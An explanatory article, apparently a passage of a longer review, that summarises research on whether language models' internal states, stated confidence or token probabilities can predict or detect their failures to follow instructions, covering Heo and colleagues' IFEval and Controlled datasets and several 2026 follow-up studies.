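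The test used one instruction type, so differences in difficulty between types cannot explain the result, which makes it a useful complement to the AUROC figures. However, it covered only 20 prompts and two of the four models. Phrasing is also a feature of the prompt, so a probe that detects clear wording would predict success even if the model held no estimate of its own abilities.

Dong and colleagues offer indirect support for the finding about familiarity. They tried to predict whether a model would follow an instruction from the prompt's perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability and is low for familiar kinds of text. The AUROC was 0.497 for one model and 0.529 for the other, where 0.5 is chance, so models were no more likely to obey prompts that looked familiar.

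Their main experiment measured how much small changes to a prompt affect whether a model follows it. They wrote nine variants of each IFEval prompt: three reworded it, three added a constraint that did not conflict with the original, and three changed a detail such as the number of words or put the same requirement in a different context. A model passed on a prompt only if it obeyed the original and all nine variants. The strongest of the 46 models they tested, GPT-5, obeyed 95.9% of the original prompts but passed this test on only 78.4%.

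Some of that fall comes from the stricter scoring. If a model had a 95.9% chance of following each prompt and the ten results were independent, it would pass all ten only about 66% of the time. GPT-5's failures are therefore concentrated on certain requests, as one would expect if some are harder than others.

Rewording alone caused fewer failures. GPT-5 obeyed the original and all three reworded versions in 90.4% of cases, so for about 30 of the 541 prompts it obeyed the original but failed at least one rewording. The figure was 86.5% with the added constraints and 88.7% with the changed details. Most of the other models also did best with rewording. Phrasing clearly still matters for a model near the top of the scale, but it isn't the largest source of failure. This doesn't contradict Heo and colleagues' result, which only shows what one direction in two small models is most closely related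 to.

For constraints that a program can check, another remedy needs no access to the model's internal state. Dong and colleagues had models write several responses to each prompt and kept one that passed the check. On the ten-prompt test, Qwen3-4B with three attempts per prompt did better than Llama 3.3 70B, the best open model, with one. Predicting failure from internal representations would be more useful where no such check exists, such as when a user asks for a tactful tone, but IFEval leaves out constraints of that kind.

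### Comparing a probe with the text of the prompt

Comparing a probe with a classifier given only the prompt's text can show whether the probe detects more than the prompt's surface features. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, training linear probes on representations from before the response to predict whether a model would succeed at maths and coding problems. The probes did substantially better than predictions from the question's length or from its vocabulary, with rare words weighted more heavily. For maths and coding, at least, the internal state seems to hold information about success that is hard to get from a simple count of words.

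A classifier based on the prompt's word counts would be a demanding baseline for Heo and colleagues' prompts, because a constraint's type can be identified from its wording. If a probe still did better, the evidence for an internal signal would be much stronger.

Lugoloobi and colleagues also found that linear probes predict less well when a model reasons at length before answering, as many newer models do. When they set OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to reason at length, a linear probe's AUROC in one test was 0.64, while a small neural network reading the same representations reached 0.76. On another measure, the neural network lost more accuracy than the linear probe, so some of the information may really have become harder to reach. A model that reasons for several pages can find a problem and change its approach, so its state before the first word has less to do with how the response turns out.

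## Whether a model can tell that it has broken an instruction

A system can also look for failures after the model has written its response, most simply by asking the same model whether it followed the instruction. In *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* (ICLR 2025), Heo, Xiong and colleagues measured how well this and several other methods work. Miao Xiong, of the National University of Singapore, was also working at Apple at the time.

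Their main example is a psychological counselling assistant that must avoid topics that could cause trauma, though they also had assistants for healthcare, fitness and nutrition in mind. If the counselling assistant breaks its rule but reports low confidence, software can hold back the response until a person has reviewed it. This safeguard works only if the model's confidence is lower when it has broken the rule.

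### Doubt about facts and doubt about obedience

Most measures of a language model's uncertainty are designed for factual questions. Semantic entropy, for example, compares the meanings of several answers to the same question. If a model names three different cities as the capital of one country, it is probably guessing.

Responses can differ in meaning and still follow the same instruction. Heo and colleagues gave the example of two sentences about regular exercise, one on stronger muscles and one on lower stress. Both follow the instruction, but semantic entropy would be high because their meanings differ. The researchers therefore left out methods that compare several responses and tested seven that score a single one.

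Three of these have the model assess the response. For verbalized confidence, the model gives a score from 0 to 9. For p(true), the prompt asks whether the response (A) follows instructions or (B) does not, and the researchers record the probability that the model assigns to "A". The normalized version is

p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.3 and "B" 0.1, with the rest going to other words, the plain score is 0.3 but the normalized score is 0.75. The plain score drops whenever the model is more likely to answer in another format, which is unrelated to obedience.

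Another three use the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens of the response. Sequence probability multiplies them together, so it shrinks as a response gets longer. Perplexity corrects for length:

perplexity = exp(−(1/t) · Σ log p_i)

Here t is the number of tokens and p_i is the probability of token i. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the sequence probability is 0.35 for ten tokens and 0.12 for twenty, but the perplexity is 1.11 in both cases. Mean token entropy measures how widely the model spread its predictions at each step. The seventh method is a linear probe, trained on 70% of the responses and tested on the rest.

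### Near chance on IFEval

The first test used IFEval and the same four models as the study of internal states. The models followed between 54% and 64% of the instructions, which left many failures to detect. Verbalized confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.53, barely better than guessing. The best result was 0.61, for sequence probability with Llama 2 13B, but the same method scored 0.48 with Phi-3 mini.

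Heo and colleagues found three features of the data that make such figures hard to interpret. One is length. Llama 2 7B's failures averaged 298 tokens and its successes 241, which favours any score that falls with length. But on keyword instructions, three of the four models wrote longer responses when they obeyed.

The quality of the writing also affects the scores. Heo and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how well each response did its task, regardless of whether it followed the instruction, then compared Llama 2 7B's average verbalized confidence in four groups.

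| | Good response | Poor response |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed the instruction | 7.53 | 7.00 |
| Broke the instruction | 7.42 | 6.64 |

Llama was more confident in good responses that broke the instruction than in poor ones that followed it. Quality shifted the score by 0.53 to 0.78 points, while following the instruction shifted it by only 0.11 to 0.36.

The prompt probably explains part of this. The model had to give an overall score, with higher numbers for "better overall performance", rather than a specific score for compliance, so a model that marks down a dull but obedient response is following the prompt correctly. The p(true) prompt is a fairer test because it is about compliance, but even the normalized version reached only 0.47 to 0.57 on IFEval.

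Finally, some models make more blatant mistakes than others, and these are easier to notice. When GPT-4 scored how well responses followed their instructions, the gap between successes and failures was 1.11 points for Llama 2 13B but only 0.54 for Llama 2 7B. Heo and colleagues concluded that the smaller model's errors were subtler. But GPT-4 gave even that model's failures an average of 6.56 out of 9, so it may have missed many of them.

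### Three datasets that separate the causes

To remove these problems, Heo and colleagues built datasets in which every model assesses the same responses, so no model gets an easier test. They kept only responses that GPT-4 rated highly for task quality.

For the Controlled datasets, GPT-4 wrote correct, clearly wrong and subtly wrong responses of similar length. One prompt asks for a short résumé for a refinery operator that includes the words "friends" and "Hanson". The correct version has both words, the clearly wrong one has neither, and the subtly wrong one has "Hanson" but uses "colleagues" instead of "friends". Controlled-Easy has 429 correct responses and 411 clearly wrong ones, and Controlled-Hard has the same correct responses and 381 subtly wrong ones. The four models and Llama 2 70B wrote the 714 responses in the Realistic dataset, which vary naturally in length.

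On IFEval each model assessed its own responses, but the new datasets use shared responses, so each model assesses text by GPT-4 or, for the most part, by other models. The new datasets therefore test whether a model can recognise a broken instruction in a given text. Recognising its own failure could be harder, because whatever caused the mistake might also make the model overlook it.

The table gives the range of AUROC across the four models. The probe figures are for the middle layers.

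| Method | Controlled-Easy | Controlled-Hard | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.64–0.71 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.48–0.53 |
| Normalized p(true) | 0.54–0.72 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.51–0.56 |
| Plain p(true) | 0.45–0.56 | 0.44–0.48 | 0.47–0.51 |
| Perplexity | 0.58–0.62 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.42–0.52 |
| Sequence probability | 0.42–0.48 | 0.47–0.52 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.43–0.57 | 0.46–0.57 | 0.46–0.51 |
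| Linear probe | 0.72–0.79 | 0.51–0.58 | 0.61–0.72 |

### Clear errors, natural responses and subtle errors

On Controlled-Easy, the probes did best for all four models. Verbalized confidence came second for three of them, and normalized p(true) came second for Phi-3 mini. Heo and colleagues took the gap between probes and self-assessment to mean that the models' internal states hold information about compliance that is missing from their answers.

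GPT-4 wrote the wrong responses on request, so a probe trained on them might partly learn to recognise deliberately bad writing. In the résumé example, the clearly wrong version also changes the operator's experience from the five years given in the prompt to ten.

Sequence probability did well on the Realistic data but worse than chance on Controlled-Easy, where the responses are similar in length. This is strong evidence that it was mostly measuring length.

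The probes' lead on the Realistic data is less secure than it looks. The paper's averages weight eight types of instruction equally, although only 12 responses involve an instruction about which language to use. A 30% test set would contain about four of these responses, and this type contributes a perfect 1.00 to three of the four averages. Without it, the probes average 0.59, 0.60, 0.61 and 0.68, and only Phi-3 mini's probe clearly beats sequence probability.

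No method averaged more than 0.62 on Controlled-Hard. The probes, which worked well on clear errors, drop to between 0.48 and 0.53 when the language instructions are again left out, which is about chance. If the counselling assistant must avoid two topics and mentions one, that is a subtle error in the paper's sense, and verbalized confidence would rank the response above one that avoids both in nearly half of all comparisons.

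Heo and colleagues also noted that smaller models often assessed responses better than the larger Llama 2 13B. Mistral 7B did best on verbalized confidence, and Phi-3 mini did best on normalized p(true). These models come from different developers, so their training may matter more than their size. Within the Llama family, the larger model did better on both measures on Controlled-Easy.

The models obeyed instructions to avoid punctuation at most 24% of the time, but their verbalized confidence still separated good from bad responses fairly well on Controlled-Easy. Heo and colleagues suggested that models may recognise this failure but be unable to avoid it, because nearly all their training text has punctuation. This is plausible, but the AUROC for punctuation is within 0.02 of each model's average, so the results are not evidence that punctuation is special.

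### Evidence from newer models

All four models date from 2023 or 2024 and have at most 13 billion parameters. The authors acknowledged that they tested a narrow range of instructions and that the models might have seen similar tasks in training. Newer models break far fewer simple instructions, and their remaining failures may well be mostly subtle, which would make Controlled-Hard the more relevant test today.

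Dong and colleagues found that the verbalized confidence of two newer Qwen models was also close to chance on instruction-following prompts, which suggests that the problem persisted for a while. Most other recent work concerns questions with right and wrong answers, so it is only indirectly relevant to following instructions.

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest comparison, covering 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, up to Qwen3. On eight multiple-choice tasks, each model gave an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 10. The researchers compared that score with the probability the model had assigned to its chosen option. The average correlation across individual questions was 0.135, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

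Newer models were not consistently better, as the correlation fell from 0.34 for Qwen2.5 to 0.22 for Qwen3. Extra training to follow instructions made the scores less accurate. The typical gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers was 0.29 for models with this training and 0.19 for those without. Many models gave nearly every answer a high score, which makes it hard to tell good answers from bad by their scores. Opening the prompt with praise, criticism or nonsense raised the scores further without making them more informative.

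Weak scores can still help a little. Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question from GPT-4.1 nano and took a vote among them. Accuracy was 73.1% when every answer counted equally and 78.3% when they weighted each answer by its verbalized confidence.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) offers an explanation for the gap between probes and self-assessment. In three open models, Miao and Ungar found one direction in the internal representations that tracks whether the model will answer correctly and another that tracks the confidence it will state. The two are almost at right angles, so a change in one predicts little about the other. When they read the first signal and steered the model's stated confidence towards it, calibration improved by a factor of four to seven.

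Probing a model's internal states does not always give a better measure of whether it is right, though. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), probes predicted a model's verbalized confidence fairly well, but predicted whether its answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.59.

In one experiment on constraints, self-report was more accurate than probing. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without five common ingredients, such as garlic and butter. Asking the model which ingredients it would use predicted what it left out with 87.8% accuracy, against 83.8% for the best probe and 77.4% for a guess based on how often it avoided each ingredient. But when asked which ingredients they would avoid, the trained models named fewer than 0.2 of the five on average.

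Self-assessment also has some value for agents. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) tested five models on multi-step tasks, including airline and retail customer service. Asking a model whether it had succeeded was the best low-compute method in most settings, but no method was reliable in all of them. Repeating the task and comparing the actions or outcomes was often the strongest approach. This avoids the problem with the two exercise sentences, because attempts can differ in wording and still count as consistent.

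*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) covers the most recent models in this group. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, revised research proposals while a simulated user pressed for more novelty and detail. They could nearly always restate the original constraints, but their final proposals often stretched or broke at least one. Claude Opus 4.6, used as the judge, flagged this in 7.9% of GPT-5.4's conversations and 93.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's. When GPT-5.4 was the judge, it flagged 42.1% of its own conversations.

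Kruthof's AI judges had much the same task as the models in the Controlled datasets, which was to find broken constraints in a given text. Human raters found a violation in 30 of 109 proposals, but the judges gave only five of those 30 a score of 2 or lower out of 4.
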